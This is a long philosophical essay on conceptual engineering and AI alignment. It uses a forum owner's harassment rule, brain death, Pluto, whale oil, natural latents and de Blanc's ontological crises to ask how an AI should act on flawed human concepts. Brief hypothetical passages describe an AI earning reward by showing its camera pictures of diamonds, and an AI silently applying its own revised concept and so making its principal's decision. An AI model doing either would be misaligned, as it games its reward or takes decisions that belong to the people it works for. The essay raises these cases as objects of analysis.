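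Van de Poel has a plausible explanation of why the 1968 adaptation succeeded. Some concepts are generic, such as *freedom*, *control* and *death*, which people use in many settings for many purposes. Others are specific and have a fairly clear purpose in one setting. The Harvard committee designed a specific concept, *brain death*, for bedside and transplant decisions, and did not directly try to redesign *death*. Pope Pius XII had been equally careful in 1957. When anaesthetists asked him whether an unconscious patient on a ventilator was dead, he declined to answer and referred the question back to the doctors.

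Samuela Marchiori and Scharp instead read the same history as a change in the meaning of *death*. Van de Poel replies that people were much less enthusiastic about the report when they understood it that way. But for the families who use New Jersey's religious exemption, the specific concept was never separate from the generic one.

### Does a better concept change the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that an exact replacement doesn't help anyone who was puzzled by the original concept. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. Cappelen and Plunkett give a cruder example, in which someone who revises the concept *cow* until it applies to foxes has started talking about foxes instead of improving the concept.

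Philosophers risk wasting a discussion this way, but an AI risks failing to follow its instructions. The forum owner asked the AI to remove harassment. If the AI works out an improved concept and applies that instead, it may no longer be doing what the owner asked, even if the new concept is better by every standard the owner would accept.

Cappelen replies that a word's meaning can change while its topic stays the same. Two people who say "Jill is smart" may have slightly different cut-offs for "smart" in mind, so their words differ a little in content, but we can still report that both said Jill is smart. In the same way, people who used "family" a century ago and people who use it more broadly now are all talking about families. Cappelen treats sameness of topic as basic and doesn't try to define it.

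This is a fair account of how people report one another's speech, but it doesn't help the forum owner much. "The AI removed harassment" might be a correct report under both the old concept and the new one even though the AI took down forty posts that the owner would have left up, which is what matters to the owner. Cappelen also doesn't define sameness of topic, so an AI can't use his reply to tell when it has changed a concept so much that it has changed the topic.

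Another reply is that a revised concept continues the old one if it serves the same function, however much its extension changes. Van de Poel, who thinks that concepts are tools with purposes, goes further and argues that even giving a concept a new function doesn't discredit the project. An AI can test a revision by checking whether it keeps the old function. If the owner's rule exists to stop people driving each other off the forum, extending it to cover crowds would pass this test, but extending it to cover bad spelling would not.

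The test works best for specific concepts, because a generic concept such as *freedom* serves too many purposes for anyone to check them all. Even on the forum, the test allows too much. A ban on all messages to sellers would pass, because it would certainly stop members from driving sellers away. To exclude such a ban, the owner would have to list the other things that the rule must not damage, such as warnings to buyers, and would probably leave some out.

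The remaining reply is to accept the charge. Scharp doesn't claim that ascending truth is what people meant by "true" all along. David Chalmers has suggested that philosophers stop arguing about what freedom really is and name the related concepts freedom₁, freedom₂ and so on. An AI could likewise tell the owner that it has a concept, harassment₂, which also covers crowds, and that adopting this concept would remove forty more posts.

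Cappelen objects that this will not always work, because words have effects of their own. A law that gave same-sex couples every right of marriage under the name "zwagglebuggle" would not have satisfied all the campaigners. But on the forum, those effects are a reason to be open about the replacement. A member who receives a notice that they have harassed someone will take it as a serious accusation. If the AI sends that notice to sixty people who each asked one polite question, it punishes them with the force of the old word for something that word may never have covered.

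For an AI, then, the most useful reply seems to be to accept that the new concept replaces the old one, and to use function to narrow down which replacements to consider. The AI needs to know whether the owner wants it to act on harassment₂, which it can find out only if it doesn't present the new concept as the old one. It doesn't need to know whether harassment₂ is "really" harassment.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

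After replacing a concept, people can still argue about which concept gets the old word. Josh Dever, in another chapter of the collection, imagines Brown and Black arguing about Pluto. Brown sorts bodies into primary planets, including Earth, and dwarf planets, including Pluto. Black sorts them into solitary planets, including both Earth and Pluto, and belt planets. Once they have explained their schemes, they agree on every fact, but they can still disagree about which group should have the plain name "planet".

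David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers argue for different ways of using a word while they appear to be describing something. Cappelen's test is to imagine an all-knowing god announcing that the word "torture", as English speakers now use it, does not cover waterboarding. People would almost certainly keep arguing over whether waterboarding is torture, because they care about what governments may do to prisoners.

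Dever considers the view that there is no need to choose between concepts, since a complete theory could include both the truths stated in Brown's terms and those stated in Black's. It may be wise for an AI to store both concepts too, but it can't both leave a post up and take it down, so it eventually has to act on one of the concepts.

The astronomers in Prague voted on a dispute like Brown and Black's. Resolution 5B would have inserted "classical" before "planet" in the definition. The eight bodies would have become classical planets, and dwarf planets could have counted as another kind of planet. The vote affected only what the bodies were called. The members rejected the proposal, and Pluto was no longer classified as a planet.

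Their standing to decide this rested partly on habit. Ekers (2006), then the IAU's president, explained in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* that the union had been the arbiter of planet and satellite names since 1919, though no national or international law enforces its decisions. Still, in October 2006 the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), a society of American planetary scientists, told teachers that some astronomers were protesting how the union had drafted the resolutions and conducted the vote.

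Van de Poel thinks that experts can have authority over a specific concept, because its purpose is clear and they are the ones who carry it out. He thinks nobody has comparable authority over a generic concept such as liberty. Ronald Dworkin proposed an account of liberty on which it doesn't conflict with justice, and Bernard Williams objected that this hides a real political struggle between people who want different things. Van de Poel agrees with Williams and thinks that even an elected government should not redesign generic concepts for its citizens.

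By this standard the forum owner has standing to decide what the forum's rule against harassment covers. They have none to decide what harassment is in law, or in their members' marriages. An AI company whose model answers questions about harassment for millions of people is in a much weaker position than the owner, because no single setting limits what its revision affects. (A model's answers may also change how people use the word, which is a separate problem.)

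### The case against improving concepts

J. L. Austin gave the best-known reason for caution, which is that ordinary language contains the experience of many generations, so a distinction that has survived in it probably marks something. Austin still thought that people could improve on ordinary language, and Cappelen replies that a tool that developed so messily is unlikely to be the best available. Both seem right. An AI that sees no purpose in a distinction should first suspect that it has missed the purpose. The forum owner's habit of leaving civil complaints up might be an example of a distinction whose purpose is easy to miss.

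Van de Poel objects that a generic concept has no single function against which to measure an improvement, and that it is tied to many other concepts, so changing it alone may do harm elsewhere. On this view, Haslanger's definition was bound to fail as a redesign of *woman*. Van de Poel prefers Mark Pinder's reading, on which the definition is a tool for making people notice an injustice and can succeed even if nobody adopts it. An AI could offer a forum owner a striking redefinition for the same purpose, but it would be a bad idea for the AI to start using that definition to decide which posts to remove.

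Another doubt is whether anyone can change a meaning on purpose. On many theories, a word's meaning depends on events long ago and on the whole pattern of its use since, which nobody controls. Cappelen argues that we would have no more control if meaning depended only on what is inside speakers' heads, since people don't control most of that either. On his view, talking about what a word should mean, like talking about crime in Baltimore, is worth doing but offers little hope of a predictable effect. Haslanger answers that feminists did change how people think about gender, through books as well as laws, and that Cappelen cites little history or sociology to show otherwise.

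The dispute matters less for an AI that enforces rules. A new instruction can make the AI apply a revised concept of "harassment" to every post at once, even if English speakers don't change what they mean by the word. This makes revision much easier than Cappelen supposes, but also riskier, since members may keep using the word in its old sense while the AI applies a different one.

### A worked case: AI safety

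Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, fully assess the concept of AI safety. They borrow Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines how they sort cases. Many researchers would say that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice these researchers often count only work on catastrophic harm from future systems, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Research on bias, privacy or misinformation then looks marginal, although it plainly aims to reduce harm.

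They propose two purposes for the concept. It should explain what makes the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help reduce the harm that AI causes. Then they compare the three candidates.

The catastrophic concept serves the first purpose badly because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on present models, and many of its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such things. The engineering concept leaves out theoretical work, such as work on whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power. The broad concept covers all of this but still excludes work on whether an AI's power over people is legitimate, unless that work aims to reduce harm.

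On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the concepts. The broad community chooses projects by how much harm they would prevent, while the other two rule some projects out in advance. They argue that work on catastrophes would still come first in the broad community if it prevented the most harm, and would lose only its automatic priority.

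The first comparison is fairly convincing. The second is weaker, because it assumes that the broad community ranks projects by the harm they would prevent. Any community that did this perfectly would do better than a restricted one, but real funders and committees follow fashion and favour results they can measure soon. A narrow concept might therefore protect a topic that would be neglected under a broad one. The verdict also depends heavily on the purposes chosen. Someone who wanted the concept to mark out a danger studied by no other field would probably reach a different verdict.

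Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognise Strawson's problem. They warn that a concept too far from the usual understanding of the field "risks simply changing the subject", but they also want to allow surprising verdicts, and they give no measure of how far is too far. Suppose a foundation asks an AI to pick out the AI safety proposals from a pile of grant applications, including one about biased hiring software. An AI that copies the foundation's past decisions may follow the operative concept and reject that proposal, while one that follows the definition on the foundation's website may accept it. The paper gives the foundation good reasons to choose the broad concept, but the foundation hasn't chosen it yet, and an AI that acted as though it had would be making the foundation's decision for it.

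### Language models as conceptual engineers

An AI might help people think about how to change a concept even if it shouldn't make the decision. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether language models can refine definitions the way philosophers do. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including *friend*, *weed* and *to lie*. One copy of a model looked for a case that the definition got wrong, another repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. In one set of runs, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds.

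Some of the early counterexamples were good. When the definition of a game was "an activity done for fun", a model pointed to a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying it. All five human judges (a philosopher, a linguist and three philosophy graduate students) accepted this counterexample. But over 50 rounds the definitions grew from 11 words to an average of 95, and the longer ones tended to become lists of special cases. Their accuracy rose only in the first two rounds, and only a little. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made little difference.

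The human judges disagreed with Opus about what counts as a good counterexample. On the same 60 cases, the judges accepted 32 percent on average and Opus accepted 60 percent. Individual judges differed from Opus 108 times, and in 96 of those Opus accepted a case the human rejected. For example, one definition of a game required rules, and a model generated children's make-believe without rules as a counterexample. Opus accepted it, but four of the five humans denied that such make-believe is a game.

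Philosophers disagree about such cases too, and the five judges agreed only moderately with one another. Drucker and Mahowald also had no human players to compare the models with, and they used Opus to rate the definitions. Newer models may do better. The task was also easier in one way than conceptual engineering, because the models only had to capture a concept people already have, not say what it should be.

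Still, a model that accepts too many counterexamples will keep repairing a definition that people are happy with. If the forum owner left it to refine *harassment* overnight, it might produce a page of exceptions, many of them answers to objections the owner would have dismissed. The owner would do better to ask for a few hard cases and judge them personally. By Opus's own generous standard, 69 percent of its first counterexamples were valid, but only 17 to 30 percent were valid from the sixth onwards.

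## What a mistaken concept refers to

Conceptual engineers change concepts that fall short, but sometimes the concept may need no change. Suppose a jeweller in 1650 sends an assistant to buy gold and believes, as many alchemists did, that gold is a mixture of sulphur and mercury. The assistant can carry out the order perfectly by buying gold, because the jeweller's concept already referred to gold and only the jeweller's account of it was wrong.

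This suggests a general answer to the worry about aligning an AI to flawed concepts:

1. What a concept applies to depends partly on the world, including facts its holder doesn't know.
2. So the holder can be wrong about what falls under their own concept.
3. An AI that acts on the concept aims at the things it applies to, whatever the holder believes those things are.
4. So the AI departs from the holder's mistaken verdicts without changing the concept.

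If the argument works, an AI can stay faithful to a concept without preserving its holder's mistakes. The forum owner could just ask the AI to remove harassment, and an AI that found out what harassment is would correct the owner's bad rulings. The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, and therefore on what connects a word to the things it applies to.

### Descriptions and samples

On the description theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description that its users associate with it. "Gold" would refer to any heavy yellow metal that bends easily and doesn't rust. This explains how people can learn a word from a dictionary, but it makes it too hard for their descriptions to be wrong. As the encyclopedia article *Natural Kinds* explains, if beliefs fix what a word refers to, a large enough change in belief changes the reference too. Physicists a century ago had a very different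 theory of electrons, so on this view they would have been writing about something else and couldn't have been wrong about electrons.

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for the causal theory of reference. On this theory, people introduce a word for certain samples, others pick it up from them, and it goes on referring to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature. For gold, that nature is having 79 protons in each atom, so iron pyrites was never gold, even though it is yellow and shiny. A thing can also belong to a kind without fitting the usual description. Tigers would still be tigers even if the people who first described them had suffered from optical illusions and the animals were not four-legged, tawny or carnivorous, a case described in a passage that deRosset (2011) quotes in teaching notes on Kripke.

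*Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973) imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and seas has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated as XYZ. At normal temperatures nobody could tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same thing on both planets, then correct themselves after analysing the liquid. Putnam then sets the story in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have done that analysis. Someone on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts about "water" and still have referred to different liquids.

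Speakers can refer to something without knowing much about it. Someone who can't tell a porcini from a chanterelle can still order either one, because other people can tell them apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Most philosophers are now externalists, meaning they accept that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head (Sarah Sawyer, New Statesman, 2025).

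Samples alone can't fix a word's reference, even for gold and water, where the first step looks secure. A gold ring is a sample of gold, but also of metal and of jewellery, so pointing at it doesn't settle which of these a new word names. Philosophers call this the qua problem, and a common answer is that the speaker must already have some idea of the sort of thing they are naming, such as a substance. The forum owner's past rulings are samples too. The posts they removed may have been cruel, persistent, annoying to the owner and mostly written by newcomers. An AI can't tell from the posts alone which of these features the owner meant to pick out.

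### Whale oil in New York

Whether people were wrong to call whales fish depends on which theory you accept. On the causal theory, they were wrong about what "fish" referred to. On Carnap's account, zoologists replaced one concept with a more fruitful one, and the earlier speakers needn't have been wrong. The difference matters to anyone carrying out an instruction written before the change. A New York jury faced a similar problem in 1818, when it had to decide whether a law on fish oil covered whale oil.

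New York required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state, to protect buyers from contaminated oil. Anyone who failed to comply owed $25 a barrel. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued for the penalty, and Judd replied that whale oil was not fish oil.

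Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former senator, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice.

An AI enforcing this law would have charged Judd $75 if it had used the everyday category and nothing if it had used Mitchill's. Mitchill was right about the animals, but the verdict was reasonable, because the law was about barrels of oil, and a buyer can be cheated with bad oil whether or not it came from a fish. Putnam's division of linguistic labour doesn't settle which category to use, because there were two kinds of expert. Zoologists knew what whales were, and people in the oil trade knew what they bought and sold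 as fish oil.

The legislature settled it instead by limiting inspection to fish liver oil while Judd was asking for a new trial. The judge, Richard Riker, took this as implicitly confirming that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused the request. Maurice resigned because the job was no longer worth having.

A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so any complete branch of the family tree that contains both lungfish and salmon also contains cows and whales. All gold has 79 protons, but there is no comparable underlying nature that all fish have and whales lack. *Natural Kinds* reports that some philosophers doubt whether Kripke and Putnam's theory works for biological kinds in general.

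### Jade, phlogiston and planets

In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones called jade were two chemically different minerals. Chinese carvers had worked one of them, nephrite, for thousands of years before large amounts of the other, jadeite, arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. If "jade" refers to whatever shares the nature of the samples, then what it refers to depends on which samples count. If only the oldest count, it refers to nephrite alone, but if all the jade in a shop in 1850 counts, it refers to both minerals or to neither.

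After chemistry revealed that the stones called jade were two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, people went on calling both jade. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte has argued that they could just as properly have reserved the word for nephrite, so the chemical difference didn't determine what to call the stones. An AI filling an old order for jade therefore has to look at what the buyer wanted it for. A museum replacing a missing piece of an ancient ritual set needs nephrite, but a jeweller may well want jadeite.

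The word "phlogiston" referred to nothing, because nothing does what phlogiston was supposed to do. Oxygen is the real substance most closely involved in burning, but burning things take oxygen in, and chemists thought they gave phlogiston off. Still, some of the chemists' other terms did refer to something. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury and collected oxygen, which he named "dephlogisticated air". Philip Kitcher has argued that the phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley was talking about the gas he had collected, and to nothing when he meant air without its phlogiston. If Priestley asked an AI for a jar of dephlogisticated air, it could give him oxygen, but if he asked how much phlogiston was in a lump of charcoal, it could only tell him that phlogiston does not exist.

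*Planet* is a different case because its rival definitions, one based on roundness and the other on whether a body dominates its orbit, both pick out real groups of bodies. The planets known in antiquity belong to both groups, so they don't settle which group the word referred to. Astronomers discovered facts that forced them to choose a definition, and they chose by vote. It would therefore be misleading to tell someone who taught astronomy in 1990 that Pluto was never a planet, though it would be right to tell a prospector that pyrite was never gold.

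The argument works well for gold. For whales, whether it works depends on what the instruction was for. For phlogiston, it shows that the holder was wrong but gives no new target. For jade and planets, someone had to decide what each word would cover.

### Fairness without its author's examples

Ronald Dworkin gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on chemistry, so it can apply to moral concepts. In a 1972 essay for The New York Review of Books, he attacked an assumption behind President Nixon's demand for "strict constructionist" judges. The assumption was that a vague clause in the Constitution covers only the acts its authors had in mind, or would have condemned if they had thought of them.

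Dworkin compares this with a parent who tells their children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind but expects the children to apply the instruction to situations the parent never thought of. If a child later convinces the parent that something the parent had considered fair was unfair, the parent will say the instruction covered it all along. In Dworkin's terms, the parent has appealed to the concept of fairness without laying down their own conception of it. To lay down a conception, the parent would have had to list their verdicts on controversial cases or tell the children to follow a particular theory, such as Bentham's utilitarianism.

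The US Constitution bans "cruel and unusual punishments", and execution was a standard punishment when the clause was adopted. Dworkin thought that fact should have little influence on the Supreme Court. He argued that the drafters had appealed to the concept of cruelty, so the judges could follow the clause only by deciding for themselves what is cruel.

This fits the forum owner very well. They said their own idea of harassment isn't good enough, which makes it about as clear as anyone could that they don't want the AI to treat that idea as final. For moral concepts, this is the best argument that being faithful to a concept can require departing from its holder's judgments. The argument depends on how people give instructions, and assumes only that some conceptions of harassment are better than others.

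But the children in the example have to develop their own conceptions, and an AI that did the same would apply its own theory of harassment to every post. Dworkin saw that the meaning of a text doesn't settle who should have final authority to interpret it. Someone can believe that citizens have moral rights beyond those stated in law and still think that elected bodies should decide which rights to recognise. Similarly, an AI could agree that the owner's instruction extends beyond their current rulings and still leave hard cases to the owner.

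Antonin Scalia, a later Supreme Court justice, disagreed about the meaning itself. *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes from Pomona College, summarises his reply that such clauses are abstract but also "dated". On this view, the ban on cruel punishments can cover a device invented after 1791, but judges should apply the 1791 standard of cruelty. An AI that took this approach would apply the owner's present standard to crowds and any other new case, and would never revise it. That might suit an owner who was happy with their standard and only worried about new cases, but it doesn't suit one who distrusts the standard.

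### When there may be no right answer to find

Dworkin's argument assumes that one conception of fairness can be better than another, which a sceptic can deny. If there are no moral rights beyond those the law grants, then a judge who "corrects" the authors' conception only replaces their preferences with the judge's own. Dworkin replies that the sceptic has to hold that nothing is right or wrong, that only the general interest matters, or that an individual's interests cannot conflict with the community's. Few American politicians could accept any of these. That is a good reply to Nixon, but it shows only that scepticism is hard to accept, not that it is false.

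The objection has more force against the causal theory. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) lists *witch*, *Aryan* and *phlogiston* among categories whose standing is in dispute. There were no witches, because nobody had the powers that witches were supposed to have. But courts that tried people for witchcraft had plenty of samples, and the people they convicted may have had things in common, such as being poor, old and on bad terms with their neighbours. If "witch" referred to whatever those samples shared, there would have been real witches, and an AI could have helped the courts find more. To conclude that there were none, we have to go back to the description of a witch.

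The same thing could happen on the forum. If the owner has always been harsher on newcomers without noticing, many of the posts they removed came from new accounts. An AI that searched for the hidden nature of harassment might find this pattern, which is real, and enforce the owner's prejudice more consistently than the owner did.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem by imagining a moral Twin Earth. Suppose harm mostly guides our use of "wrong", while broken duties mostly guide its use on the other planet, where the word plays the same role in people's lives. If "wrong" worked like "water", we and they would be talking about different things and have nothing to argue about. Yet it seems we would disagree with them about what is wrong. So we can't assume that a moral word refers to whatever guides its use.

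Some rulings on harassment are still better than others. The owner can be wrong about who followed whom, inconsistent from one week to the next, or careless about the rule's purpose. But these are errors by standards the owner already accepts. There may be no further fact about what harassment really is to settle the cases those standards leave open.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar question from the technical side. People cared about things like friends and trees long before anyone had heard of the quantum fields they consist of. In a model of the world, such things are latent variables, which help explain what people observe but are not directly observed themselves. An AI might predict the same observations with quite different latent variables. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what in the AI's model, or in the world, corresponds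 to the variables that people care about. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the AI must build its own goals on those things, not merely keep track of "quoted human concepts".

Abram Demski's follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, applies this to concepts that may be defective. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might understand these links and have no variable for depression. It shouldn't try to convince people that depression has been cured, and it shouldn't go back to the cruder human model either. Wentworth suggested translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that a good translation may not exist, and would rather the AI use whichever models people believe track what they care about. For example, a patient might trust an outstanding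 psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own.

Demski also discusses people whose whole morality rests on keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep their honesty and diligence and drop the explanation. They might drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or keep only what they would have valued anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, and Demski thinks they would need philosophical help. This is like phlogiston with much more at stake, because the concept's failure to refer gives no hint of which reaction is right. (How an AI should rebind its own goals when its model of the world changes is a separate problem.)

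### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when translation is possible. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable, Λ, is recoverable from Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

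- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Λ accounts for everything that connects the two parts.
- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is zero or very small.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is a good example. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, measuring one portion gives no further information about another that is well separated from it.

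Suppose Alice's Λ is natural and Bob uses any variable that also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must then carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. That includes information about Λ, since either part reveals Λ, so Bob's variable determines Λ. Only a natural variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

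The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines which side that was to within about 0.12 bits.

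If everyday concepts resemble temperature, this is a mathematical version of the argument about gold. A person with a bad theory of heat could still share the concept with an AI that had a very different theory. They would only need to agree on predictions about the two parts of the world.

But natural latents don't always exist. If depression is a web of problems, then insomnia and exhaustion may remain correlated even among people who are equally depressed, which violates mediation. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, a strict one does too. According to a correction in the online forum version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw and the question is still open. Wentworth expects that everyday concepts will need more complicated structures made of several natural latents. In a comment on *The Plan −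 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's report on the research programme, a reader objects that concepts like love and humour may be natural for human minds but much less so for an AI.

The theorem applies when people have a mistaken conception of a concept that meets its conditions, but not when the concept itself is defective. A concept that fails the conditions might be confused, like *phlogiston*, or valuable, like *humour*, and the mathematics gives no way to tell which. A concept can also meet the conditions and still be the wrong one to use. Circulation is close to a natural latent, because doctors can check it at the wrist or the neck and it explains why the two pulses agree. But in 1968 the Harvard committee still wanted a new test for death that didn't depend on circulation.

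### Concepts that compete for new experience

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that the boundaries of concepts change, using Pluto as an example. Hu treats an agent's entire experience as one long string of data, I, which the agent splits into concepts. In the simplest case there are two, P₁ and P₂. Any two of I, P₁ and P₂ must be enough to reconstruct the third, so that concepts stay grounded in experience.

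Hu then measures how wasteful a split is. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. The excess information in a split is K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I), and it is high when the parts repeat each other or contain things that weren't in the experience. Roughly, a new piece of experience X goes to P₁ if K(X | P₁), the length of the shortest description of X given P₁, is smaller than K(X | P₂). Nobody can compute K exactly, so for text Hu suggests using a language model's probabilities. The more predictable a passage is after some examples of a concept, the fewer bits it takes to describe. If someone later finds a shorter description, X can move to the other concept, and over time concepts grow, shrink, split and merge.

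One agent can pass a concept to another with a small seed. If two people watch a video and one points to the cat in the first frame, the other can follow the cat through the rest. Hu proves that, apart from a small error term, the seeds for a split of experience must be at least as complex as the split's excess information. A few examples can therefore transmit a concept only if it divides experience fairly cleanly.

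The forum owner could use this method by giving the AI five clear cases of harassment and five of ordinary criticism and letting it sort the rest. Unlike natural latents, the method is meant for concepts with unfinished boundaries, and it would classify the sixty polite questions. Read one by one, they look like any other customer's questions, so "ordinary" would probably describe them in fewer bits. If the AI also had the times of the messages and the post that prompted them, describing them as the work of a crowd might be shorter. Neither result would depend on whether the seller deserved protection.

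An owner who needed hundreds of examples to convey a concept might suspect that it was muddled, though it might just be complicated and worth having. A short seed isn't a good sign either, since "anything a newcomer writes" is very easy to transmit. So Hu's method can repair a concept only where the better concept also describes experience more briefly. It would probably move whales from the fish to the mammals if its data included enough anatomy, and Judd would have kept his $75, but if it had the oil merchants' account books instead, it might have left them with the fish, as the jury did.

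## Ontology identification: keeping a goal when the picture of the world changes

The jeweller's order for gold survived the discovery that gold isn't a mixture of sulphur and mercury, but an AI's goal might not survive a similar discovery. Suppose programmers define a goal in terms of the things their AI currently believes in, and the AI then learns that the world consists of something else. An ontology is the kinds of things that a model of the world contains, and ontology identification is the problem of finding, in the AI's changing model, the things the goal was about. The forum owner already knows that their concept is inadequate, but here the AI's own learning exposes the inadequacy, perhaps long after anyone last looked at the goal.

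### The diamond maximizer

Alignment researchers use an imaginary AI, the diamond maximizer, to explain the problem. Its only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition, carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms, so they don't have to define anything as complicated as human values. They also assume the AI has unlimited computing power.

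Giving this AI its goal is already hard. It could predict what its camera will show by searching through all possible programs for those that best fit the past images. But a program that predicts images well need not contain anything labelled "diamond", and no general rule exists for identifying which part of an arbitrary program represents diamonds. If the programmers rewarded the AI for seeing diamonds, it could earn the reward by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

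So suppose the programmers restrict the AI to models that they can read. They know about atoms, but not about what is inside them.

1. Every universe the AI can consider consists of indivisible atoms. A carbon atom is an object of type 6.
2. The goal counts the type-6 objects that are bound to exactly four other type-6 objects.
3. The AI's instruments pick up evidence of nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would go on wanting diamonds.
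4. The AI can't reach this conclusion, because no universe it can consider contains protons. Its simplest remaining explanation is a universe of indivisible atoms that contains an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the camera.
5. The AI therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer, which doesn't exist. It ignores a diamond on the table in front of it, unless moving the diamond might somehow affect the outside universe.

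Letting the AI believe in protons wouldn't be enough if its goal still counted type-6 objects, because every universe made of protons would score zero whatever the AI did. Let p be the probability it gives to universes of indivisible atoms, and let D(a) be the amount of diamond it expects in them if it takes action a. The expected value of the action is then p × D(a) + (1 − p) × 0, so the best action is the one with the largest D(a), even if p is one in a trillion. The AI therefore behaves exactly like one that can't believe in protons.

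The programmers wanted the AI to rebind its goal by attaching the value it had placed on type-6 objects to nuclei with six protons. This seems obvious to people but is hard to state as a general rule. The AI might also need to rebind long before it discovers new physics, if it finds a more efficient way to represent the same objects. Rebinding can also raise questions that the old goal didn't settle. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and someone who had never heard of neutrons can't have had a view on whether it counts. The AI could ask its programmers, but it may have trouble finding them if it defines a programmer as a thing made of carbon atoms.

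### Translating the new model into the old one

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies how agents revise their models of cause and effect, similarly treats it as reasonable to assume that an agent observes its utility variable whatever else it sees. De Blanc finds goals about inputs unsatisfactory for AI, because builders care about the world, and an agent may learn to manipulate a signal that only stands in for it.

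De Blanc instead translates the goal. Let U give a utility to each state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a function φ that maps each state of the new model to states of the old one. If a new state s matches a single old state, its utility is U(φ(s)). Since the match is rarely exact, φ gives probabilities. A new state might correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, and its utility is then the probability-weighted average of theirs.

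The method needs models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a signal from its sensors. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a second function φ⁻¹ that goes the other way, so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible:

- Actions: start in a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly.
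- Sensors: corresponding states should lead the agent to expect the same signals.

Both tests also run in the opposite direction. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and uses a computer search to make the total mismatch small.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares (0.503 and 0.496). The right end therefore gets utility 1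 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

Suppose instead that the programmers had wanted the agent on the third of the four squares. The same φ gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to the fourth square. That is correct if the programmers meant "next to the right end", but wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end", perhaps because there is a charging point there. Both descriptions fit the same square in the four-square corridor, so nobody had to choose between them. De Blanc's tests compare only movements and signals, so the reason for wanting the agent on that square has no effect on the result.

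De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hopes others will find better ones. A faster search would still have no information about the charging point.

### What the in-between cases are worth

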